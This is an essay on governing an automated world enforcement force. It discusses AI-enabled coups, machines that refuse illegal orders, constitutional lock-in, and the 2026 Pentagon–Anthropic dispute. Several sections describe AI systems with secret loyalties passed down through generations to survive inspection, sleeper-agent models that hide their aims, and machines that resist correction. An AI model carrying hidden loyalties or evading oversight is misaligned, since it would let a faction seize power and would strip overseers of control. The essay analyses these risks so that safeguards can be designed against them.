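Forethought identifies three things that could make coups easier. The simplest is that AI systems might be openly loyal to whoever leads an institution. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since people will look closely at any AI that a government proposes to arm. In its scenario, the military hurriedly buys robot soldiers under threat of war, and the president reasonably argues that they should obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. Later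 the president gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

A coup leader wouldn't need to control the whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Afterwards the new ruler could replace the generals and ministers who had helped him, so they too would have reason to worry.

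A world authority would face the objection that critics raised to Clark and Sohn's peace force, that a committee couldn't run an army. In an emergency the objection would have some merit, especially if the machines fought faster than a committee could meet. Every crisis would therefore give the authority's chief executive a respectable reason to ask for sole command.

### Secret loyalties

AI systems might also appear to serve the public while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the most likely person to arrange this, though a government official or a foreign spy could also try.

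The method depends on AI systems building other AI systems. An executive first replaces most of his engineers with AI that follows his instructions, then orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, until one designs or runs the robots that an army buys. Even a careful inspection by the army could miss the loyalty, because it is by then several generations old and the systems carrying it have worked hard to pass inspection.

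In one of the report's stories, Dr Reeves, a well-meaning man who runs a centralized American AI project in 2030, fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he builds loyalty to himself into everything it buys. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. A reader might find the story plausible because his first step isn't obviously villainous.

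Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought concedes that such deceptions are still crude, and that inserting one takes so much technical work that a company's staff would probably notice. It expects both obstacles to shrink once AI does the work. Tests for hidden goals will also improve, so detection may keep up. Detection is least likely to do so if one company is far ahead of its rivals, because outside auditors would then be using weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

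Clark and Sohn tried to prevent this sort of capture by letting no country supply more than 3 per cent of the force. The equivalent for an automated force would be a limit on how much of its AI any one country could supply. But a 3 per cent limit would require at least 34 countries able to build frontier AI. When Forethought's report came out, only three companies, all American-owned, had ever led the difficult science benchmark it used.

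### Exclusive access to the best systems

A faction could seize power without anyone's misplaced loyalty if it alone had the most capable AI. Forethought thinks access may narrow in two stages. First, the cost of training could force most developers to stop competing, or a government could merge them into a single project. Then, within the remaining organizations, AI could replace the researchers who now need to use the newest models, leaving a few executives or officials in charge of a very large AI workforce.

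A faction could hack an existing automated force. A single shared flaw could give it access to thousands of machines, especially if AI from one company had designed most of them in a hurry. The faction wouldn't have to control every machine, since it could switch most of them off and use the rest.

A faction could also build its own force. Raising a private army has always been slow and conspicuous, and it takes many people, any of whom might reveal the plan. In the report's scenario, a company automates its research and then its factories. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has his robots manufacture an army of tiny drones. A law against private armies would not have applied to him earlier, because he owned only robots and factories until that week.

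The last method would work on human officers. Coups often succeed because everyone believes they have already succeeded. If most officers consulted the same AI adviser, plotters who had hacked it could make it tell them all at the same moment that the army supported the coup and resistance was pointless. In Moscow, each refusal made the next one safer, but this message would make refusal seem more dangerous, and a single officer could do little to check what the others really thought.

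The report calls the overall risk "alarmingly high" without putting a number on it. That seems too confident to me, because the report describes several routes to a coup but doesn't estimate how hard each would be. Most of the routes need AI much more capable than anything available in April 2025, and several need one group to have a long lead. If half a dozen rivals had similar systems, they could find flaws in each other's systems and watch each other's factories. A world authority that had banned rival AI projects for safety would have given up that protection.

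### A coup with nobody outside

A faction could gain world power by first taking over one country. Forethought points out that fast AI progress might make the leading AI country far stronger than all others, so whoever seized its government could effectively control the world. A faction could also seize a world authority that already governed everyone.

Other countries greatly helped the people who resisted in 1989 and 1991. East Germans had been escaping to the West through Hungary all summer, and West German television showed the rest what they were missing. The Los Angeles Times' *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany* reported that the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, publicly condemned the police violence against protesters. The Soviet Union had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and left them in their barracks. Two years later, Western governments refused to recognize the coup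 plotters in Moscow, who badly needed foreign credit.

After a coup in a world authority, no outside country would be left to intervene, take in exiles or set a better example. Bostrom's worry about bad singletons therefore also applies to a good one that a coup could turn bad.

Members could keep their own armies as insurance against a usurper seizing the world force. Suppose five blocs each have a strength of 20 and the world force has a strength of 50. The force could defeat any two blocs together but would lose to three. A usurper would have to keep three blocs from uniting against him, which gives the world a real chance of stopping him. However, three blocs could also unite to defy a lawful ruling, and a usurper could attack the blocs one at a time, using the same superiority that lets the authority enforce its rules. This insurance improves as the authority weakens, so a singleton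 couldn't have it at all.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, observed that democracies avoid coups partly because the losing side expects decent treatment and another chance to win. They also rely on soldiers who would refuse to join a coup. Once machines replace those soldiers, whether the constitution survives depends on whom or what the machines obey.

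Shulman therefore wants the machines to reject illegal orders, as the law already requires human soldiers to do. The machines must also resist illegal attempts to change them, because a refusal would only briefly delay a plotter who could then reprogram the machine.

Somebody still has to choose the machines' motives. Shulman proposes that rival factions audit the machines together, explore how different principles would work in practice, and approve the final version by a large supermajority. He compares this to the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both main parties because people wouldn't trust a commission run by one of them. He also suggests very fast court supervision, and more frequent elections if technology starts changing ten or a hundred times faster. Ideally the arrangement would include several countries as well as several parties.

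He isn't keen on automated armies. He hopes for general disarmament, but thinks that in a world with thousands or millions of robots per person, having a security force without AI would be almost the same as disarming. Any ban would need enforcing too, which would again raise the question of who controls the enforcers.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) turns the duty to refuse into a general design rule. A law-following AI serves its principal loyally but won't obey an illegal order or use illegal means to carry out a legal one. *Treaty-Following AI* applies the same idea to agreements between states. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that without such a rule, governments will get the "henchmen" that paper describes.

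Some proponents of legal constraints on AI prefer law to morality as a constraint because elected legislatures make laws, the texts are public, and courts interpret them. They also think that punishment after the event would do little to restrain a government's machines. They imagine a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine to make an example of him, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI did the same thing by deceiving the medical staff, American law might leave him with nobody to sue, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person".

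O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test AI agents before giving them sensitive jobs, and to exclude any that don't reliably follow the law. Courts could cancel directives that came from henchmen. Law-abiding agents could refuse to work with agents that couldn't prove they had passed the test, which would make it hard for a plotter to slip a few henchmen into a law-abiding force.

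The law would have to impose duties directly on machines. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes this as the central innovation of the proposal for law-following AI, which would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a person. Some scholars at a Cambridge workshop on the idea worried that it would distract from the companies that build the agents, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Few of them disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

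The rule works best against crude coups, because a machine with even a basic grasp of criminal law should refuse to shell a parliament. It is weaker against a faction that changes the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it. The vote was 444 to 94, well over the two-thirds the constitution required, but the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers filled the hall. The vote would have met Shulman's supermajority requirement, and a machine that checked only the count would have obeyed Hitler from then on.

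A better machine would check whether the deputies had voted freely. That takes judgement, and Lawfare reports that the workshop raised the question of whether such a system should interpret laws literally or according to their purpose. Suppose a world constitution forbids the executive council to dissolve the assembly, so the council postpones the assembly's next session for five years. A machine that interpreted the ban literally would allow this. One that considered its purpose would refuse to lock the assembly's doors, but it could also refuse lawful orders whenever its interpretation of the constitution differed from the council's.

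### Dividing the force

Forethought agrees that AI should follow the law, and proposes safeguards in case it doesn't. For armies, it mainly recommends that no single person command enough machines to stage a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to persuade subordinates. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require approval from several people, and perhaps a court could veto it.

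Armies should also buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, but this reduces the risk of a coup only if the loyal machines would recognize a coup and fight it. Suppose three companies each supply a third of the machines, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. If a coup needs two-thirds of the force, the chance that at least two suppliers are disloyal is only about 0.7 per cent, and they might serve different masters. But if a third is enough because the other machines stay passive, the chance that at least one supplier is disloyal is about 14 per cent, nearly three times the risk with a single supplier.

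The report recommends that AI companies divide development between teams and give auditors the training data, the code and access to the model's internal workings. Security should hold even against the chief executive. Engineers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places and check regularly that the model hadn't changed. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty already present when the fingerprint was recorded.

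More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding AI weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human troops could put down a human uprising. This rule is attractive for a national army. Under a world authority, everyone is a citizen, so the rule would allow its machines to fight only other machines. That may be worth considering. Robots could destroy forbidden weapons and rebel drones, but the authority would need human police to arrest anyone, and those police might hesitate or feel loyal to their home countries.

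A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that a leader could not remove some of them alone, that other powerful people might resist, and that safeguards are harder to drop if they are well justified and reduce productivity only slightly. It adds that many would-be dictators may act only when a chance appears. It also argues that as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, almost everyone has a reason to support strong protections. That is a good argument for writing the rules early, because once one government is clearly ahead, it knows that it is likely to benefit from weak rules.

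### Choosing between rival governments

All of these safeguards depend on the machines being able to distinguish a coup from a lawful transfer of power. Shulman mentions the Latin American crises in which the president and the congress opposed each other, and the supreme court backed one of them or was split. The military then decided the outcome by picking a side.

Honduras shows how awkward the choice can be. In June 2009 its Supreme Court ordered the arrest of President Manuel Zelaya, who was pressing ahead with a vote on constitutional change despite court orders against holding it. Soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica, although the constitution barred the state from exiling citizens. Congress replaced him the same day, and the UN General Assembly condemned his removal as a coup. A law-following soldier might have arrested Zelaya but refused to fly him out of the country, and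 his supporters would still have called the arrest illegal.

A world authority's machines would have less legal guidance than a national force's, because a new world constitution would lack the centuries of cases that national courts can draw on. If the assembly dismissed the council and the council called the vote invalid, a divided world court might leave the machines to decide who governed the planet.

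The automated forces could stay inactive until the humans settled their dispute. But that would favour whoever already occupied the offices and controlled the communications, and it would leave the world without enforcement in the meantime. A state that wanted to build forbidden weapons would have a strong reason to prolong the dispute.

Shulman's joint audits would help with disputes that the factions think of in advance. For example, the factions could agree what the machines should do if the court split evenly, before anyone knew whom the answer would favour. But a plotter with a capable AI could search the constitution for a case the factions had missed and arrange for it to happen. Forethought similarly warns that military leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that the machines would accept.

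### Refusing orders and accepting correction

Shulman's second requirement is that the machines resist illegal reprogramming. This makes them safer from usurpers, but if their makers gave them the wrong goals, they may also resist the people trying to correct those goals. Limiting the requirement to illegal changes solves this problem only if the machines understand the law correctly.

| Situation | Machine that accepts any change from whoever holds the keys | Machine that accepts only changes it judges legal |
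|---|---|---|
| A lawful government corrects a fault | The correction works | The correction works if the machine recognizes the government |
| A usurper has the keys | The usurper gets an army | The machine resists if it recognizes the usurper |
| The machine misunderstands the law | A lawful government can fix it | The machine may fight the repair |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous for a world authority, because no other army could stop the machines. A faulty force might wrongly identify the whole assembly as plotters.

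Raising the number of votes needed for a change makes the force harder to capture but also makes repairs easier to block. If 15 governments hold the keys and 10 must agree, a faction needs 10 governments to capture the force, and any 6 can block a repair. If 13 must agree, 3 governments that benefit from a fault can keep it in place.

Separating the power to stop the machines from the power to redirect them could ease the conflict. Forethought proposes a remote off-switch under human control that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. A few governments acting together could be allowed to use it, while giving the machines new goals would still require the large majority. A usurper who captured the switch could then only shut the machines down.

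He might be content with that if he had a secret force ready elsewhere. The switch would also bring back the veto that Baruch tried to abolish, because a few governments could turn off the police to avoid being punished. The authority could require more governments to agree before the switch was used, but then fewer coalitions could stop a faulty force in time.

The authority could also make the machines harder to correct over time. At first they would accept correction easily, and the members would keep their own armies in case somebody abused that access. After years of testing, the members could make the machines resist all but the most widely supported changes, and then disarm. The risk of capture would be greatest in the early years, and the risk of an uncorrectable mistake would be greatest later. This plan works only if the testers find the serious faults before a faction gains control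 of the machines.

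## Rules that later generations cannot change

Even if the testers found every fault, the machines would still enforce the rules their makers wrote, and the makers might have been wrong. The lock-in objection to an automated world force is that a later generation could face an army that worked perfectly but enforced a rule nobody believed in any more. The closest thing to a real test of this objection is the history of national constitutions, some of which contain clauses that no legal procedure can amend.

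The objection to binding later generations is much older than AI. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs to the living, & not to the dead". He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that a government that lapsed on a fixed date might leave the country with no government at all, and that the living owed something for what the dead had won for them, such as independence. *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025), in Journal of the American Revolution, excerpts the exchange.

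### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) found that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years, the age at which Jefferson thought they should expire. Their earlier working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), describes the data, which cover all 792 new, interim or reinstated constitutions in independent states from 1789 to 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. By the end of the period, 518 of these had been replaced and 82 formally suspended, so about three quarters were no longer in force.

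Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. About 7 per cent lasted less than two years, and only 19 per cent could be expected to last fifty. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. By 2014 only 14 of about 900 constitutions had lasted a hundred years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), though many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier.

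Elkins and colleagues also estimated how easy each constitution was to amend. In their model, a constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend. Their explanation is that a president who can't legally change a rule that is in his way will throw out the whole constitution. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and wrote another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted another term got their constitutions amended, and the constitutions survived.

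The gap between 70 and 13 per cent is probably less reliable than it looks. Ginsburg and Melton later compared 790 constitutions and found that the formal amendment rules didn't significantly predict how often countries made amendments, so a country's habits may matter more than the wording of its rules.

A flexible constitution also survives partly by dropping some of its original rules. Norway's 1814 constitution banned Jews from entering the kingdom. Parliament repealed the ban in 1851, and the constitution is still in force. Ginsburg and Melton conclude in International IDEA's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014) that constitutions must adjust with the times. Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet commissioned to entrench his dictatorship, was heavily amended and outlasted the dictatorship.

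These figures show how often people have wanted to get out of the rules they inherited. We can't use them to estimate how long a constitution would last with an automated force defending it, because that force would stop the kind of presidents and crowds who ended earlier ones.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Germany has the best-known unamendable clause. Facts about Germany's *Inviolable* explains that two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend most of the constitution, but not the articles on human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Article 79(3) of the constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, bars any amendment affecting the principles of those articles (1 and 20), the division of the country into federal states, or the states' basic role in making laws. The drafters, working four years after Hitler's death, wanted to prevent any future dictator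 from dismantling democracy by legal means.

Even this clause leaves room for argument. In 1968 parliament amended the Basic Law to let the security services tap telephones in secret, with review by a parliamentary body instead of a court. Two years later the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three, and the dissenting judges thought it violated Article 79(3). The clause also doesn't explicitly protect itself from amendment, so a two-thirds majority might try to repeal it first and the protection of human dignity afterwards. Most German lawyers think that would be illegal, but if machines guarded the Basic Law, the question would have to be settled before the vote.

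Few people today would object to what Article 79(3) protects, but the US Constitution of 1787 used the same device to protect the slave trade. It barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that rule until then. South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803 and imported about 40,000 Africans over the next four years. Congress couldn't stop these imports, but it banned the trade from the start of 1808, as soon as the Constitution allowed.

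A later proposal had no expiry date. Early in 1861 Congress tried to keep the southern states in the union by approving an amendment that would have forbidden any future amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. If enough states had ratified it and an automated force had been enforcing it, the machines would have treated the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, as an illegal act that they had to prevent.

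### The exits an automated force would close

A constitution normally has no enforcer of its own. Judges have no troops, and the president commands the armed forces. Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution holds when enough citizens and officials expect each other to resist a breach. Anyone who resists alone will probably lose, so each person needs some assurance that others will join in. A written text helps because everyone can see what counts as a breach.

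On this account, a rule needs continuing support, because once people stop respecting it, they stop defending it, and somebody gets rid of it. An automated force would keep defending the rule even after people stopped respecting it.

The most direct way for later generations to escape a rule they cannot change is to ignore the amendment procedure. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required every state to agree to any change. The convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles, but it wrote a new constitution, which took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. An army of machines loyal to the Articles would have had to enforce the original amendment rule, which would have meant arresting George Washington, who chaired the convention.

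Courts can change rules less visibly, by reading old words in new ways. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer where a court can review laws against them, presumably because judges can update a text that politicians can't. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an AI judge that would be restored from its original copy for each hard case, so it would return to the founders' meaning every time.

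Some constitutions end in military defeat. Japan's 1889 constitution lasted until the country lost the Second World War and adopted a new one under American occupation. A world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it. Other rules lapse because officials become ashamed of enforcing them and start ignoring violations. Machines would ignore violations only if someone had designed them to.

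People have used all these exits for bad purposes as well as good ones. Vargas used the first to stay in power, and a force that closed it would have stopped him. The case for closing them depends on whether the founders left a good enough legal exit.

### Mistakes at the founding

Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia wouldn't join the union without the slave-trade clause, so others who disliked the trade accepted the clause. A treaty setting up a world authority would need the consent of governments that disagree about far more than the thirteen American states did, so it would probably contain some bad clauses too, even if its founders were good people.

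Outsiders often help people notice such mistakes. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland and published his life story in 1845, which put him at risk of recapture. He left for Britain and Ireland, where slavery was illegal, and spent nearly two years lecturing against it. His supporters there bought his freedom. If a world government had permitted slavery everywhere, Douglass would have had no refuge abroad, and Americans could not have compared their country with one without slavery.

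The more a world authority controlled, the more of this pressure it would remove. If its machines enforced only a ban on weapons of mass destruction, countries could still have different laws on everything else and learn from each other. A mistake about which weapons to ban would last, but one country's mistake about marriage or religion would not bind the others. The lock-in objection therefore gets stronger with each subject the founders add to the constitution.

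The worry about permanent rules is strongest if one person writes them. Caplan's fear of a lasting totalitarian world state is mostly about what such a ruler could do to people. MacAskill's Forethought essay adds reasons to expect that the ruler would choose badly. People who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so he thinks extremely bad outcomes, such as torturing enemies for entertainment, are more likely than if an average person became dictator. The dictator also wouldn't have to justify his moral views to anyone or hear opposing arguments.

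MacAskill's last reason applies even to a kind dictator. When groups with different values share power, they can trade, so if one cares mainly about preserving nature on Earth and another about settling space, both could get most of what they want. A single ruler has nobody to bargain with, so anything he doesn't value may disappear. MacAskill concedes that a dictator could later give up power or think hard about his values. I put more weight on the lack of argument than on the personality traits, because it would affect any ruler, including one who inherited the position or took it reluctantly.

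The population's views might also stop changing. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die, and MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality. If most future beings are AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, each generation could build successors who agree with it. Even if humans kept having children with their own opinions, an AI judge kept in place since the constitution was written would continue to represent the founding generation's views.

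### From ten years to permanent

Granting the authority power for a limited time might not prevent all this. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders would use each secure period to win a longer one. After the first three periods, of 10, 20 and 40 years, almost nobody who had voted for the original grant would be alive.

The power can grow in scope as well as duration. MacAskill suggests that a group might at first only make sure it stays in office, and later start making particular laws permanent. Or the whole world might commit itself to a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to many more. He thinks the point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

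Each extension could also look reasonable to the people making it. A liberal government might think it reckless to risk fascists winning power later, and a fascist government would feel the same about liberals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that human leaders would need an unusually stable order just to live out their lives in safety. They might set up central enforcement of treaties and continuous checks on important AI systems for that purpose alone. Once they had these in place, making the order last ten or a hundred times longer might take little extra effort.

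The German law of 1933 that let Hitler's cabinet legislate without parliament was due to expire after four years. A parliament of Nazis renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

An automated force could make an expiry date firmer than that. Its designers could build the machines to shut down after ten years, even in a declared emergency, unless the member states voted to renew their mandate. This would work only if the leaders couldn't reprogram the machines, build others or control the vote. Madison's objection would also apply again, because the world might have no enforcement at all if the mandate lapsed. Still, this would be much better than a temporary grant of power that relied on the leaders to give it back.

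### Fixing the procedure and leaving the laws open

*AGI and Lock-in* also suggests limiting the damage by making an institution stable against everything except a few sources of change that it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The machines would then protect the procedure for changing laws and enforce whatever laws it produced. Finnveden and colleagues think this might appeal to people who don't know what the distant future should look like but want their descendants to be able to decide in safety.

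This is a good answer to much of the objection. Under such an order, a majority could have ended the American slave trade in 1788. But the voting rules would be much harder to change, and founders can get those wrong too. In 1788, most eligible voters were white men with property.

Switzerland shows how a flawed electorate can slowly correct itself. Swiss men rejected votes for women in national elections by about two to one in 1959, then accepted them by a similar margin in 1971, when women could already vote in nearly every other European country. In the last canton to hold out, men refused women the vote in local affairs until 1990, when the Federal Court reinterpreted the constitution and overruled them. Foreign examples and a flexible court therefore helped Swiss women gain the vote, and a world authority with a fixed constitution might have neither.

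Somebody also has to maintain the procedure by registering voters, counting ballots and deciding who is a citizen. AI would make the last task much harder. If AI systems could vote, whoever owned the most computers could make copies of them until the copies formed a majority. If AI systems couldn't vote, a world made up mostly of them might deny the vote to most of the beings who deserved one. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an AI judge that would interpret what "preserving democracy" means in such cases, but its answer would depend on what its makers had taught it. A government that chose its citizens' preferences, as MacAskill describes, could also keep winning honest elections forever.

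Persuasive AI could corrupt a vote without anyone tampering with the ballots. Suppose 70 per cent of voters want to repeal a bad clause, and repeal requires a two-thirds majority. Changing the minds of only 4 voters in every 100 would keep the clause in place. If most people took their political advice from one company's AI, a slight bias in its answers might change that many minds, and the machines guarding the polling stations would detect no fraud. If those machines policed persuasion as well, they would be deciding which arguments people may hear.

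Jefferson saw a weaker version of this problem. He argued that laws should expire even if a majority could repeal them, because the people can't assemble themselves, factions capture the legislature, and bribery corrupts its members. If the bad clause lapsed every nineteen years unless a majority renewed it, its defenders would start with 30 per cent support and have to win over more than 20 voters in every 100, which would take a much larger and more visible deception. But good rules would also lapse unless renewed. A ban on weapons that could destroy civilization shouldn't depend on winning a vote every nineteen years, so the founders would still have to choose a few rules to make permanent.

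In his 2022 book, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", a period of perhaps centuries in which humanity would stay safe and debate its values before doing anything irreversible. Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any central power strong enough to limit competition for that long could itself freeze the world's values. A force strong enough to protect voting from every possible enemy would pose the same danger, since only its design would stop it from abolishing the vote.

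### Would a world government rot?

Hanson's other worry, that a world government might decay, seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he asks whether global governance would behave like systems that grow and renew themselves, such as a biosphere or an industry with many competing firms, or like systems that decay. Large software systems decay because each hurried change ties together parts that used to be separate, until further changes cost too much and the owners start again. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, and he thinks empires rot too. A world government would also face no outside competition, which would leave its politicians freer to fight each other over the spoils.

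He uses the same examples against MacAskill's claim that immortal AI could hold its values steady. Cities, clubs and firms can last for a very long time, yet their values still change. This is a fair objection to the idea that immortality alone would keep values steady, but like Barnett's appeal to history, it relies on institutions that couldn't reset their officials.

If rot always destroyed governments quickly, a world authority couldn't last for a million years and the lock-in objection would lose most of its force. Hanson's evidence is mixed. He cites research finding that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die in a given year than young ones, so organizations can decay and still survive. But he later added a paper in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions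 generally became safer with age, although Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974 after 165 years.

Those ageing states had neighbours and rivals waiting for them to weaken. A world authority would only have to stay stronger than its own subjects, who would be living in the same decaying economy. Its schools, courts and research could get steadily worse without making rebellion easier. Hanson describes something like this in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He expects a world government of any existing kind to fail fairly soon, because such governments become less competent as they get larger. He is more afraid of a competent one. He has proposed futarchy, a system in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself and keep its residents content might be very good at blocking rivals while civilization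 declined comfortably towards extinction.

*Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that weak government may have kept past societies healthy by leaving room for competition. Stronger government would make some places go wrong faster and others improve faster, and the paper predicts that the better ones would win in the long run. A single world authority would have no competitors to replace it if it went wrong.

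An automated force is a very large software system, and decay in it would threaten the authority's survival. Its original judge would have to run on hardware that nobody had imagined at the founding, alongside weapons and sensors that engineers had patched for centuries. Restoring an old copy wouldn't help if it no longer worked with the systems around it. The machines might then split into groups with incompatible instructions, in a world where nobody else had an army. Decay wouldn't necessarily free people from a bad permanent order, because it could leave them with a useless government and a police force that still worked, or break the police force and start a war between its parts.

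Hanson asks whether keeping such systems simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot, but doesn't claim to know. For a world force, this would mean giving the machines one narrow task and leaving everything else to governments that people could still replace. Evidence from national constitutions doesn't directly support brevity. Elkins and colleagues expected short constitutions to last longer, but found that long ones did slightly better. However, a national constitution has to set out how to govern a whole country. Machines that only looked for forbidden weapons would need far fewer rules, and so would preserve fewer of their founders' mistakes.

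## Military and police use of AI in 2026, and who sets its limits

No government has an automated force yet, so nobody has had to decide how few rules such a force could operate under. But armies and police forces already use AI for some of their work, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense faced one of its AI suppliers in court over limits on that use.

### Targets, drones and cameras

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

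*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military tasks. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so this is a supplier's description of its own product. The usage policy for Claude's military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but that doesn't prove Claude was used for either.

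There is more evidence about targeting, most of it from the 2026 war with Iran. The US military confirmed using AI there and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that the military used Claude mainly through Maven, a Palantir targeting system, and that Claude allowed it to strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is the newspaper's claim, not an official measure of what AI contributed, and planners may have chosen many of the targets long before the war.

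A single officer approving a thousand targets in a day, working around the clock, would have 86 seconds for each, enough for little more than a glance. Ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per target, enough to notice that a building looks like a school. So the assurance that humans make the final decisions means little unless we know how many humans there are and what they can check for themselves.

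American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon. For decades, navy ships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly.

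In Ukraine, some attack drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a pilot has chosen, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link. Amodei calls the weapons in use there partially autonomous. He defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets with no human involved.

Police forces have automated surveillance much more than arrests. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, cites estimates that China has over half of the world's surveillance cameras, many of them with facial recognition. In Xinjiang, checkpoint cameras track the Uyghur minority and alert the authorities when anyone they are tracking leaves their neighbourhood. Police in New York and Chicago have networks of thousands or tens of thousands of AI cameras. American police have arrested innocent people because facial recognition software misidentified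 them.

Chinese police robots patrol public places, look for wanted people, and follow any they find until human officers arrive. Tokson says other robots can knock suspects over or fire nets at them, but doesn't say how often they do. New York's robots include two mechanical dogs with cameras and an arm for opening doors.

Armed forces and police are still far from automated. Soldiers still hold ground, repair vehicles and guard prisoners under the command of human officers. If every soldier and police officer stayed home, the machines could keep producing lists of targets and suspects for a while, but they couldn't hold a city. But AI has reduced the number of people a government needs for surveillance, and Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest where the authorities acquire it.

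### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

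Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

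About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

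### Who should decide what a military system refuses

In March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. According to her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic said Claude wasn't ready for these two uses and wanted the government to promise not to attempt them, while the Department said it must decide for itself what its AI tools could safely do.

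Amodei's technical argument is that today's AI is too unreliable to choose whom to kill. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Department make them more reliable, so this objection could disappear as AI improves. His political argument is that the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A human analyst could never go through them all, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thinks autonomous weapons need proper oversight, because machines can't be relied on for the judgement that professional soldiers show.

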